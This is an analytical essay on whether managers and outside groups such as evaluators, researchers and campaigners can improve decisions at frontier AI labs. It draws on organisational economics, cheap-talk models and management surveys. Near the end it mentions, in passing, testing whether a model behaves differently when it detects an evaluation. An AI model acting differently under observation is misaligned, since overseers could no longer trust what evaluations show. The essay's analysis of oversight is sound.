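# Improving decisions inside organisations, and how far outsiders can influence AI labs

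## The question and where it came from

Improving institutional decision-making means helping governments, companies, foundations and other powerful organisations make better decisions. Management scholars and consultants have worked on this for decades under names such as decision analysis, operations research and organisational behaviour. Since 2017 it has also been a cause within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many members worry that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and some have hoped to improve decisions at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would take fewer dangerous gambles if they reasoned more carefully.

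Two claims count against that hope. The first is that once a company has more than a few dozen people, the quality of its decisions is hard to improve, even for its managers. The second is that if managers struggle, outside researchers, evaluators and campaigners can do only a limited amount to improve the reasoning inside a frontier lab, because they have little or none of the managers' authority, inside information and daily presence.

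The step from managers to outsiders is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily follow. Outsiders don't depend on the boss for a promotion, and they sometimes bring something the company lacks, such as a measurement that nobody inside has had time to make. They can also change what a lab does without improving how anyone there thinks. For example, a boycott may reverse a decision without changing the reasoning behind it. So outsiders could still matter even if the first claim, about managers, is true. "A few dozen" is a rule of thumb for the size at which a leader can no longer know first-hand what everyone is doing. The exact number matters little, since the main labs passed it years ago.

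### Decision quality

Decision quality is how well people chose given what they could have known at the time, regardless of how things turned out. Suppose a hospital buys the backup generator with the best record, one failed start in a thousand, and its engineers test it every month. The generator fails anyway during a storm, and the staff have to move their patients. The hospital made a good decision that had a bad outcome. A hospital across town makes a worse decision, buying a cheaper model that fails one start in fifty and skipping the tests, but it comes through the same storm without trouble.

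Decision quality is hard to measure because an observer can learn very little from a single outcome, which depends partly on luck. Luck averages out over hundreds of similar decisions, which is one reason researchers like to study forecasts. But the choices that people most want AI labs to get right, such as whether to release a model or halt a training run, come one at a time, and much of what the lab knew when it chose stays private, so outsiders mostly have to judge the process.

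For that purpose Moss, Clayton and Green (2020), in *Improving Institutional Decision-Making*, borrowed a list of six components from professional decision analysts. People decide well when they

- are clear about which decision they actually face,
- know what they are trying to achieve and how to weigh competing goals,
- have generated real options,
- have gathered evidence that could change their minds,
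- combine all this soundly, and
- can expect the organisation to carry out what they decide.

The last item puts a good deal of ordinary management inside the definition. On this account, a leader who reaches the right conclusion but cannot get anyone to act on it has not made a good decision. Moss and colleagues also warn that many organisational decisions unfold across groups without anyone noticing that there is a decision to make. In those cases, a technique for weighing options is of no use because nobody knows to apply it.

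### Better decisions and better goals

An organisation can get better at pursuing the goals it already has, or it can take on different goals. People confuse the two by calling both "better decisions". *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Lizka V, 2021), written during an internship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes them. Value-neutral work tries to improve decisions without changing an institution's aims or singling out institutions whose aims are good. An example is developing a new forecasting method that anyone may use. Value-oriented work either tries to shift an institution's aims towards general wellbeing or gives technical help only to institutions that already have such aims.

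The reason to care about the difference is a piece of rough arithmetic that Lizka V offers as a heuristic:

benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value-alignment is how far the institution's aims agree with the public good, and it can be negative. The most important of the other factors is power. Because the terms multiply, a small improvement in decision quality does good if value-alignment is positive and harm if it is negative. In an invented example, a charity and a company are equally powerful, and a consultant raises the decision quality of each from 0.3 to 0.5. The charity has a value-alignment of 0.8, so its benefit rises from 0.24 to 0.40. The company has a value-alignment of −0.5, so its benefit falls from −0.15 to −0.25, and the consultant has made the world worse. Similarly, if a firm's only aim is to open giant factory farms, helping it plan better leads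 to more of them.

If a tool reaches every institution and improves each by the same amount, the same sum gives a good total effect when average value-alignment, weighted by power, is above zero. Lizka V considered several reasons to think it is. Institutions exist for somebody's benefit and rarely set out to do harm, and many add to economic growth as a by-product. Well-meaning institutions may also adopt new tools sooner. The argument from good intentions is weakest on the weighting by power, because the typical institution may be benign while a few very powerful ones with harmful aims dominate the total. Lizka V also knew of efficient organisations that seemed very harmful and kindly ones that were slow to change. These examples are a fair reason to doubt that well-meaning institutions adopt tools sooner, though they don't measure how common the pattern is. Lizka V's best guess was that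 institutions are, on average, at least slightly well aligned, which would make value-neutral work mildly good. Lizka V complained, however, that advocates of such work had not made the case carefully.

### From a general cause to AI labs

*Improving decision making in key institutions*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, developed from a profile that Jess Whittlestone wrote for the charity in 2017. Whittlestone argued that better decisions at important institutions would help with almost every other problem. Ian David Moss started a Facebook group on the subject in 2018. By December 2020 the group had nearly 900 members, and Moss, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green had announced a volunteer working group that later became the Effective Institutions Project. They planned to rank the world's key institutions and then review which interventions work. They wrote that whether any intervention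 could reliably make a difference on a large scale was still among the most important open questions.

The group's working definition covered both the technical quality of decisions and their "effective altruism alignment". When the group asked for comments, 43 people responded on the definition, and Lizka V reports that a large majority disliked the second part. The most common worry was that outsiders would be suspicious of people who wanted to align institutions with their own ideology. Several respondents thought the work should serve each institution's own preferences. Anyone who approaches a company from outside faces the same problem. If they say openly that they want to change the company's goals, they may never get a meeting, but if they offer only to help, they may end up serving goals they think are harmful.

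The current profile is more guarded than the 2017 argument. 80,000 Hours rates the problem as moderately tractable and guesses that between 100 and 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of intervention it favours. It says that perhaps the main concern is that organisations, especially bureaucratic ones whose incentives do not reward accuracy, may not put better methods into practice. It suggests that overcoming those barriers may matter more than inventing better techniques. It also raises an objection from economics, that businesses make money by deciding well, so the market should already have spread better methods if they existed and were easy to adopt. 80,000 Hours replies that the law has held back prediction markets in the United States, where authorities have often treated them as gambling, and that many industries do use some decision tools. Still, methods that ought to attract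 commercial backing have not caught on. Either they don't work well enough to be worth the trouble, or companies find it hard to adopt even methods that work. The claim that managers themselves struggle to improve decisions depends in good part on the second explanation.

AI labs entered this literature as one target among many. 80,000 Hours lists companies that create transformative technologies among the places where a person might foster better methods, and it treats their corporate governance as a separate lever. Other writers focused on the labs. *15 levers to influence frontier ai companies* recommends building tools and methods that the companies have no time to build themselves, and argues that outside pressure gives safety-minded employees bargaining power. In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, Raymond Arnold asked people at the labs whether a company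 can hire quickly and stay steerable, and whether its staff will really follow the safety processes it designs.

### The labs and the people outside them

The AI labs Anthropic and OpenAI each had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and now have thousands. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, against roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. At least four in five of them had therefore joined in the previous 21 months. The best figure for OpenAI is from March 2026, when Reuters (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, put its staff at 4,500 and its target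 for the end of the year at 8,000, with most of the new people going into product development, engineering, research and sales. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so its leaders also answer to a far larger parent company. *15 levers to influence frontier ai companies* counted 6,600 positions at all three labs together in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone now have well over that number.

Headcount probably understates how much there is to keep track of. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An outside group's report competes for human attention, which the study concludes has become the bottleneck.

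The labs' goals are harder to establish than their size. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the company's board. OpenAI placed its commercial arm under a nonprofit's board so that profit would not override its mission. 80,000 Hours judged this arrangement better than an ordinary company's, but possibly not enough.

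People who fear AI risk will disagree about whether the formula gives a positive or negative result for such a company. Those who trust its stated purpose will want it to make every decision as well as possible, while those who think that building these systems is itself the danger will expect a better-run lab to reach that danger sooner. 80,000 Hours treats as an open question whether working on cutting-edge models to understand and align them raises or lowers the risk. An outside group can partly avoid the dispute by focusing on one kind of decision, because people who disagree about whether a lab should exist can mostly agree that, while it does, it should know what its models can do before releasing them.

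Several kinds of outside group try to influence the labs. Academic and independent researchers publish their work and hope that a lab will read it. Evaluators test models, and a few now do so on a lab's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Campaigners such as PauseAI apply public pressure, although *Corporate campaigns work* finds a gap between the radical and moderate groups for an organisation whose permanent staff would press companies steadily on particular demands. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work. None of these groups can order a lab to do anything, and the embedded evaluators get only the access that the lab agrees to give.

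### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Economic theory can explain why good decisions should be harder to make in larger companies, and when a decision-maker has reason to believe an adviser. But a model only shows what follows from its assumptions, so measuring the size of any effect requires observation. Surveys of managers, and studies that follow them through their working days, show how widely practices differ between firms and what managers think hinders change. They provide weaker evidence about causes, because well-managed firms tend to differ from the rest in other ways too.

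Field experiments provide the best evidence on cause. Researchers give advice or evidence to some organisations, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. However, a small manufacturer or a city government is not much like a company racing to train the next AI model. Forecasting tools allow an unusually clean test of whether companies keep using tools that work, because researchers can score a tool's accuracy and separately check whether the company went on using it. If a company drops an accurate tool, saying that the tool didn't work is not a sufficient explanation.

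Evidence about outsiders is thinner. Studies of campaigns in other industries can show whether pressure moves companies at all, but campaigners usually ask for something that anyone can verify, such as dropping a supplier, which is very different from asking a company to reason better. Groups that score AI labs on safety make it possible to track the labs' published policies from year to year, but a lab may improve its documents more than its conduct, and there is no comparable set of unscored labs. Case histories record who argued for what and what the lab did next. They seldom show what the lab would have done anyway, and writers prefer dramatic cases. People in and around the labs can describe meetings that no outsider attends, but their accounts may be affected by shares, grievances, friendships with those present or confidentiality agreements.

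## Theory: why size makes decisions harder and advice weaker

A company of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Twelve people form 66 pairs and forty form 780, so a company that slightly more than triples in size has about twelve times as many pairs. The strain on each person grows more slowly, because each has only n − 1 colleagues to keep up with, but even that soon becomes unmanageable. If everyone spent half an hour a week with each colleague, that would take each person five and a half hours a week in a company of twelve and nineteen and a half in a company of forty, about half the working week.

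In practice people ration their conversations. *Communication and Influence*, a theoretical paper, assumes that talking takes time, so each person chooses whom to talk to. It quotes Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, as saying that a record of who talks to whom should roughly match the pattern of authority. On this view, most people talk mainly to their boss and their own staff. If each manager has six direct reports, a company of 43 can run on 42 reporting lines, although it contains 903 pairs of people. This saves a great deal of time, but the leader learns about most of the work second-hand, and most of the staff hear what the leader wants through someone else.

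### Control loss

Control loss is the share of a leader's intention that is lost as instructions and reports pass through layers of management. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) uses it to explain how large a firm should grow. In the simplest version of the theory, the people at each layer carry out a fraction *a* of what the layer above them intended, so *a*ᵏ of the original intention survives after *k* layers. If *a* is 0.9 and every manager has six direct reports, the figures are as follows.

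| Layers below the top | People in the company | Share of the intention that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 259 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1,555 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 9,331 | 0.59 |

Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, would need the fifth layer. Setting a to 0.9 is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on the value chosen. Four layers keep 0.81 of the intention if a is 0.95, but only 0.41 if a is 0.8.

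An organisation can try to reduce the loss by giving each manager more direct reports, which removes layers. With twelve each, 1,555 people fit into three layers, and at a = 0.9 the surviving share rises from 0.66 to 0.73. However, each manager then has half as much time for each person, so people will probably misunderstand more. If a falls from 0.9 to 0.87, the surviving share drops back to 0.66.

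Companies grow despite this because the loss of control is small compared with the gain in output. With two layers, 36 people at the bottom working at 0.81 do as much of what the leader wants as 29 perfectly directed people would. With four layers, 1,296 people at 0.66 do as much as 850. The larger company gets far more done, even though about a third of the effort at the bottom goes into things its leader didn't intend. That is a good trade-off for most products, but a worse one when the instruction is a safety rule that everybody has to follow.

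The multiplication also rests on the debatable assumption that losses accumulate from one layer to the next and nobody lower down corrects them. Calvo showed that the result depends on how managers supervise. Control loss can limit the size of the firm if employees know when managers are monitoring them. If they can't tell, the height of the hierarchy imposes no limit, presumably because people who might face a check at any moment have to work properly all the time. Unpredictable monitoring is a good answer to shirking, but it does less for honest misunderstanding, since an employee who misreads an instruction will do so whether or not anyone is watching.

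### What staff tell the boss

Leaders also depend on information from their staff, who have reasons to shape it. In the late 1980s, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the term influence activity for effort that staff spend on swaying a superior's decision instead of on productive work. Suppose two research teams want the same block of computing time, and one manager will choose between them. Each team can spend a week improving its case. If both do, the manager probably makes the same choice as if neither had, and the company has lost two weeks of research.

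The manager still has to listen to the teams, because they know things that are relevant to the choice. The manager can allocate by a fixed rule, close the discussion early, or make the outcome matter less to the people involved. Each option reduces wasted effort but loses some of the information that made the teams worth consulting. The problem tends to grow with the company, since a larger one has more teams competing for whatever the leader controls.

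*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why staff might report what the boss already believes even when the boss wants the truth. A company wants its employees to work hard at finding things out, but it can't observe their effort. It can only compare their reports with what the manager has learned independently. Careful work tends to produce findings close to the truth, and therefore close to the manager's own, so the company can reward effort by rewarding agreement.

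This works as long as employees don't know what the manager thinks. If an analyst estimates that a set of safety tests will take ten weeks and doesn't know the manager's view, the analyst's best guess at what the manager found is also ten weeks, so an honest report is most likely to earn the reward. But if the analyst has overheard that the manager expects four weeks, reporting seven is safer than reporting ten. The manager then takes the seven as independent evidence that four was somewhat low, and never learns that the analyst's own estimate was ten.

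The pressure to conform comes from the company's need to motivate people whose work it has to judge subjectively, and it arises even when nobody is foolish or vain. Prendergast concluded that a company may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest, and that it is likely to centralise decisions more than it would if employees had no reason to conform. Ewerhart and Schmitz disputed the trade-off between incentive pay and honesty in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They showed that a suitably designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can make an employee both work hard and report truthfully. So yes men are avoidable in principle, but a manager who promotes people for showing good judgement, without such a contract, is still rewarding agreement.

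### Approval rules

Even if employees were honest and understood their instructions perfectly, they would still make mistakes, and the company's approval rules would determine which mistakes got through. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, considered a company that must accept or reject a stream of projects, some good and some bad. Its reviewers are fallible and tell one another only whether they approve.

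Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two reviewers must both approve, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good projects get through and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones. If either can approve alone, a project fails only when both reject it, so 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones get through. A manager with two reviewers must therefore choose between rejecting more good projects and approving more bad ones.

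The better rule depends on how much a bad project loses compared with what a good one earns. Take a hundred projects, half of them good, and let each good one earn 1. If each bad one loses 1, requiring both approvals yields 27.5 and accepting either yields 22.5. If each bad one loses only a half, accepting either is better, yielding 35.25 against 29.75. If each bad one loses 10, requiring both approvals loses 13 and accepting either loses 207. A lab that considers releasing a dangerous model far worse than delaying a safe one should therefore want several people to have to approve each release, and should expect to delay many safe models.

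With more than two reviewers, a company can reduce both kinds of error at once.

| Rule | Reviewers | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 2 | 64% | 9% |
| Either may approve | 2 | 96% | 51% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 90% | 22% |
| Two pairs; a project needs both members of one pair | 4 | 87% | 17% |

The last two rules beat the single reviewer in both columns. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the process can be repeated. If a four-person unit of the same kind replaces each reviewer in the final arrangement, the sixteen reviewers approve 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. Screening approaches perfection as layers are added, however fallible the reviewers are, provided that they do better than chance. But reviews are costly, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988)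 found that the best number of reviewers depends on that cost and on the circumstances. For a lab racing to release a model, the main constraint is likely to be the time that reviews take.

These figures also depend on reviewers making their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer copies the first half of the time, a rule requiring both approvals lets through 19.5% of bad projects instead of 9%. Prendergast's yes men would copy the first reviewer if that person were their boss. So a manager who requires a second signature may get much less protection than the 9% figure suggests.

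Hiring can make such weaknesses last. Sah and Stiglitz compared two independent managers, who each pick their own successor, with a hierarchy in which the senior manager picks both successors. The hierarchy is more likely to end up with two competent managers, but also more likely to end up with none. Company leaders who are poor judges of people tend to be the ones choosing the colleagues who would need to correct them.

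### Formal and real authority

Even a leader with an excellent approval process may not be the one who decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows little about the options may pick something worse, and so does better to approve the subordinate's proposal if their aims are similar enough.

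Let E be the chance that the boss learns enough to choose, and e the chance that the subordinate does. The boss makes the real decision with probability E and the subordinate with probability (1 − E)e. If a busy chief executive learns enough about 20% of the questions and the head of a division learns enough about 90%, the division head effectively decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

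A chief executive might respond by studying the proposals more closely, but subordinates would then make less effort to learn about the options themselves. A subordinate gains from being well informed only when the boss isn't, because otherwise the boss's preference prevails. When E rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the subordinate's reward for being well informed falls by three-eighths. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give its managers somewhat more people than they can comfortably supervise, because an overloaded boss has to leave room for initiative. They also find that urgency gives subordinates more real authority, because a boss with little time makes only a cursory check.

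Subordinates may also keep quiet to preserve their influence. In the basic model, a subordinate tells the boss something useful only if the boss's preferred project would give the subordinate a share of the possible benefit larger than the subordinate's own chance of being informed. For example, if the boss's preferred project would give a division head half the benefit of the division head's own favourite, a division head with a 70% chance of being informed will prefer the boss not to find out.

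Economists disagree about whether a boss should delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate or ask for advice and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating is better for the boss so long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* lets the expert choose what to study, which strengthens the case for asking for advice. An expert who controls the decision studies only what matters to the expert, but having to persuade the boss is a reason to study what matters to both of them. The boss still has to choose between losing control and receiving diluted advice.

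### Whether anything changes at a few dozen people

None of these models contains a threshold at a few dozen people. The number of pairs rises smoothly with headcount, and the size at which meetings take up half the working week depends on their length. It was about forty people for the half-hour meetings and would be about eighty for quarter-hour ones. Control is lost in steps, as layers are added. If each manager has six direct reports, a company needs a third layer when it hires its 44th person, and the surviving share of control drops from 0.81 to 0.73. But the drop at the eighth person, from 0.90 to 0.81, was slightly larger, and the step at 44 moves to 32 if managers have five reports each and to 74 if they have eight. Averaged over the steps, each doubling of headcount removes about 4% of the leader's remaining control. The yes-man problem requires only a boss who subjectively appraises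 an employee, so it can arise in a firm of two.

Theory therefore supports a gradual loss that begins before an organisation reaches a few dozen people and is still continuing at five thousand. The rule of thumb fairly describes when a leader has to start relying on layers of management for most information, which is an important change. But it gives no reason to expect that a lab of thirty people would have been much easier to improve than one of sixty.

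Size also brings advantages, and the same models account for some of them. A company of five thousand can employ a team to work full-time on whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, while a company of twelve can't spare anyone. It can also afford the third and fourth reviewers who reduce both kinds of error. Aghion and Tirole argue that when firms such as Du Pont and General Motors reorganised into divisions with their own profit accounts, they probably got a clearer measure of each division head's performance, which made it easier to reward results.

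*Limits of Firm Size*, Canback's survey of the literature, quotes the economist George Stigler's remark that if size were a great advantage, small companies would soon disappear. They haven't. Canback adds that if every industry had a single best size of firm, a growing economy would contain ever more firms of that size, and this isn't happening either. The argument counts against any universal limit on firm size, but it is weaker evidence about decisions, because a firm could make steadily worse decisions as it grew and still prosper from its brand or cheap access to capital. Surveys are a better way to find out how well larger firms are managed.

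### When a lab can believe an outsider

A lab's outside advisers usually know something the lab doesn't and have slightly different goals. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a rational listener can learn from such an adviser when the advice is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to give and the listener can't check it.

*Module 4*, a set of lecture slides by Jiang (2025), presents the standard example. The adviser observes a number m, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener hears the advice and chooses an action y. The listener's payoff is −(y − m)², so the listener wants y to equal m. The adviser's payoff is −(y − m − b)², so the adviser wants y to equal m + b, where b is the gap between their aims. For an AI lab, let m be how dangerous a new model is and y how much effort the lab puts into safeguards, on the same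 scale. An outside evaluator with b = 0.05 always wants slightly more safeguards than the lab would choose if it knew the same facts.

The lab can't take exact figures from this evaluator at face value. If it did, an evaluator who found a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45 to get the level of safeguards it prefers. The lab would anticipate this and subtract 0.05, the evaluator would add more to compensate, and the figures would no longer be informative. Rough categories can still be informative, because exaggerating means moving up a whole category, which may produce more safeguards than even the evaluator wants.

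For the categories to hold, an evaluator whose finding falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two reports on either side. This condition makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w and there are N of them, the widths add up to

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

and since w has to be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.05, three categories satisfy the condition (0.6) and four don't (1.2). *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) lists the exact cut-offs. A fourth message is credible only when b is below 1/24, a third only below 1/12 and a second only below 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, the adviser can convey nothing.

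Jiang also gives a formula for how uncertain the listener remains, which we can use to measure how much the advice helps. The last column below compares the listener's average squared error with and without the advice.

| Gap in aims, b | Most messages that can be credible | Reduction in the listener's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
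| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

A small disagreement does little harm, because even three rough categories, used in place of an exact figure, remove four-fifths of the error. Because b is relative to the whole range of possible danger, an evaluator and a lab that disagree by a fixed amount will communicate better when the lab has little idea how dangerous its model is.

The categories are also uneven, which puts anyone who wants more caution at a disadvantage. At b = 0.05 their widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, from low danger to high, so a report of low danger is much more precise than a report of high danger, which covers more than half of the range. The lab can trust a cautious evaluator's reassurance, because the evaluator had no wish to give it, but it learns much less from an alarm. In the extreme case, a campaigner would tell the lab to stop whatever the tests found. Sobel (2007) notes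 in *Cheap Talk* that a listener learns nothing from the recommendation of an adviser who wants the same action regardless of the facts. The lab therefore learns nothing from the campaigner's recommendation, even if the campaigner is right.

The figures in the table are also the best case. There is always another stable outcome, which game theorists call babbling, where the listener ignores the adviser, so the adviser has no reason to say anything informative. If a lab stopped reading outside reports and outsiders began writing them only for the press, this could continue indefinitely. The lab's own expertise may also weaken advice. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that an adviser's messages can become less informative when the listener also has private information.

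In Jiang's model, advice gets weaker as the adviser's aims diverge from the decision-maker's, wherever the adviser works. Jiang's example of an adviser with different aims is a regional manager who wants the chief executive to invest more. Similarly, an employee with valuable shares and a project to defend may well have aims further from the lab's stated purpose than an academic's are. Outsiders are at a large disadvantage when they want the lab to move much more slowly than its leaders want it to.

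### What makes advice more credible

Proof is the most effective remedy. Sobel considers an adviser who wants a higher action and can prove that the true value is at least as high as an honest report says. An evaluator in this position who finds the greatest possible danger will prove it. The lab can therefore infer from silence that the danger is below the maximum, so an evaluator who finds slightly less danger also does better to prove it than to stay silent. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, so every evaluator discloses everything and the gap in aims no longer matters.

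Whether proof helps depends on its direction. If the adviser can prove only that the truth is no higher than some value, Sobel finds that no new outcomes become possible, because an adviser who wants a higher action rarely wants to prove that the truth is low. Evaluators who worry about danger can offer proof in the other direction. Someone who gets a model to carry out a cyberattack has shown that it is at least that capable, and the lab can rerun the test. Worries about how a future model might behave are harder to demonstrate, and the limits of cheap talk still apply to them.

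Advisers can also say more by comparing options. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one of them. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it is, so can't credibly say that both are excellent but has no reason to lie about which is better. In the example, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the buyer better off. A safety researcher whom the lab expects to demand more spending on everything could still be believed about which of two safeguards works better. However, Wolitzky doubts whether such results survive small changes in the adviser's preferences, and a researcher who invented one of the safeguards is unlikely to be indifferent between them.

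Advisers may also recommend the option most likely to be accepted instead of the best one. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best but gets no benefit if the decision-maker does nothing. Suppose an outside group knows that an obscure testing method would help a lab most and a familiar one would help somewhat less. If the group recommends the obscure method, the lab may adopt neither. The group therefore recommends the familiar one, and the result can be worse for both. Outsiders who have learned what a lab will accept are especially likely to do this.

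Repeated dealings discourage lying because an evaluator caught exaggerating may lose access or a reputation for accuracy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines the case between talk that carries no penalty for lying and evidence that nobody can fake, where a penalty for lying lets more information through. Sobel shows that, under fairly mild conditions, even a tiny penalty removes the babbling outcome and leaves only the most informative one. However, reputations form only when someone eventually learns the truth. An evaluator can build a record by predicting which tests a model will fail, but a warning of catastrophe that persuades the lab to take precautions may never be tested.

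Having several advisers can help too. Wolitzky explains that if two evaluators report separately, the listener can believe them when they agree and respond to disagreement with an action both would dislike, so neither gains by lying. Wolitzky calls the simplest version of this assumption unrealistic, and it clearly fails if the advisers agree on a story beforehand. A lab can also commit in advance to how it will respond to advice, which generally allows advisers to convey more information than cheap talk does. A safety framework is a partial commitment of this kind, but it helps less if the lab can rewrite it once the results arrive.

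Finally, outsiders can try to reduce b. If regulation or public pressure makes a lab want more safeguards for its own reasons, its aims move closer to those of cautious evaluators and it has more reason to believe them. This gives some theoretical support to the view of some people around the labs that outsiders are better placed to change incentives and insiders to improve reasoning.

### Outsiders and real authority

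A lab may believe what an outsider tells it and still have no use for the information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an outside group has no formal authority, so it can gain real authority only on questions where it is well informed and the lab isn't. Suppose a lab's leaders and staff already know enough to decide 80% of safety questions, and an outside group knows enough to decide 30%, regardless of whether the lab can decide them. The group's knowledge is then decisive for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the questions, even if the lab accepts every recommendation. If access to the lab doubles the share of questions the group can decide to 60%, the figure rises to 12%.

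These invented figures are averages, and an outside group can do much better by choosing its questions. If nobody at the lab has tested whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, the lab's chance of knowing the answer is close to zero, and whoever runs the test first has most of the real authority over what to do about the result. Outsiders would do worst on questions such as when to release a product, where the lab has the sales forecasts and the news of its competitors' plans. Urgency further weakens outsiders' influence, because leaders with a day to decide will mostly approve the proposal in front of them, which an employee will usually have written.

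An outside group can lose this advantage, even on a neglected question, if its goals differ from the lab's. In this model, an uninformed boss approves a subordinate's proposal because following it is, on average, at least as good as doing nothing. A lab can't assume this about proposals from a group that would welcome a year's delay for its own sake. The lab will want to check the group's findings itself before acting, and once it has, it no longer depends on the group to know what to do.

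## Surveys and close observation of managers in their own firms

The World Management Survey is the largest attempt to measure how firms manage their everyday work. The economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen, Raffaella Sadun and their colleagues began it in 2002. By 2021 it had covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals in 35 countries (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021, *World Management Survey at 18*).

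*Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) describes a survey in which an interviewer telephones a middle manager, such as the head of a factory, and talks for about 45 minutes about 18 practices. These concern how the firm monitors its work, sets targets, and hires, rewards and promotes people. The questions are open. For example, the interviewer asks the manager to describe the factory's production checks, instead of asking whether it checks every day, and then asks what a visitor walking around could tell about each person's performance. The interviewer scores each practice from 1 to 5 and averages the scores. For tracking performance, a factory gets a 1 if its measures are haphazard and don't show whether it is meeting its goals, and a 5 if it tracks continuously and keeps all its staff informed.

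The managers don't know that anyone is scoring them, and the interviewers know only the firm's name, telephone number and industry. When a second person listened in and scored the same conversation, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.887. When a different interviewer called the manager of another factory in the same firm, the correlation was only 0.51. Part of that gap is measurement error, and part reflects real differences between factories, which firms rarely run in the same way.

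### How much firms differ

Scores vary widely within every country and industry. Across the sample, 11% of firms averaged 2 or less, which means weak monitoring, almost no targets for employees, and promotion by length of service or family connection. Only 6% averaged 4 or more. Productivity varies widely too. *Why do Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries?* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2010) points out that in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile makes four times as much per worker as one at the 10th. Differences in equipment and other inputs account for only about half of that gap.

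Management practices differ even within a single company, where different circumstances and ignorance of what others do are weaker explanations than they are between rival firms. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of about 35,000 American factories, conducted with the US Census Bureau, which found that 40% of the variation in practices was between factories in the same firm. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes research by Chew and colleagues on 41 units of one food business, which made nearly identical products with essentially the same technology. After the researchers allowed for local labour markets, unions, the age of equipment and several other factors, the best unit was still twice as productive as the worst.

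The leaders of that business owned the best example and had the authority to tell the other 40 units to copy it. Some of the remaining difference may reflect local conditions that nobody measured. Even so, the difference is good evidence that managers find it hard to spread better methods through their own organisations. It also helps answer the objection that the market should already have spread any method that works. Gibbons and Henderson report that stronger competition raises an industry's average productivity and narrows the spread, but leaves much of it in place.

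Many managers don't know that their firm has a problem. At the end of each interview, the manager rates the firm's management from 1 to 10, excluding their own performance. Scur and colleagues found that most managers rate it too highly, especially in the public sector. The median answer was 7, and the answers did not correlate with the interviewers' scores. A chief executive who asks managers how well their part of the company works may therefore learn almost nothing, even if they all answer sincerely.

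### Larger firms score better

Larger firms score higher on management than smaller ones. Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues (2024), in *The International Empirics of Management*, found this in all 14 countries they studied. Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?*, found it among British firms with ten or more employees, after allowing for industry and location. This counts against any simple claim that size is bad for management.

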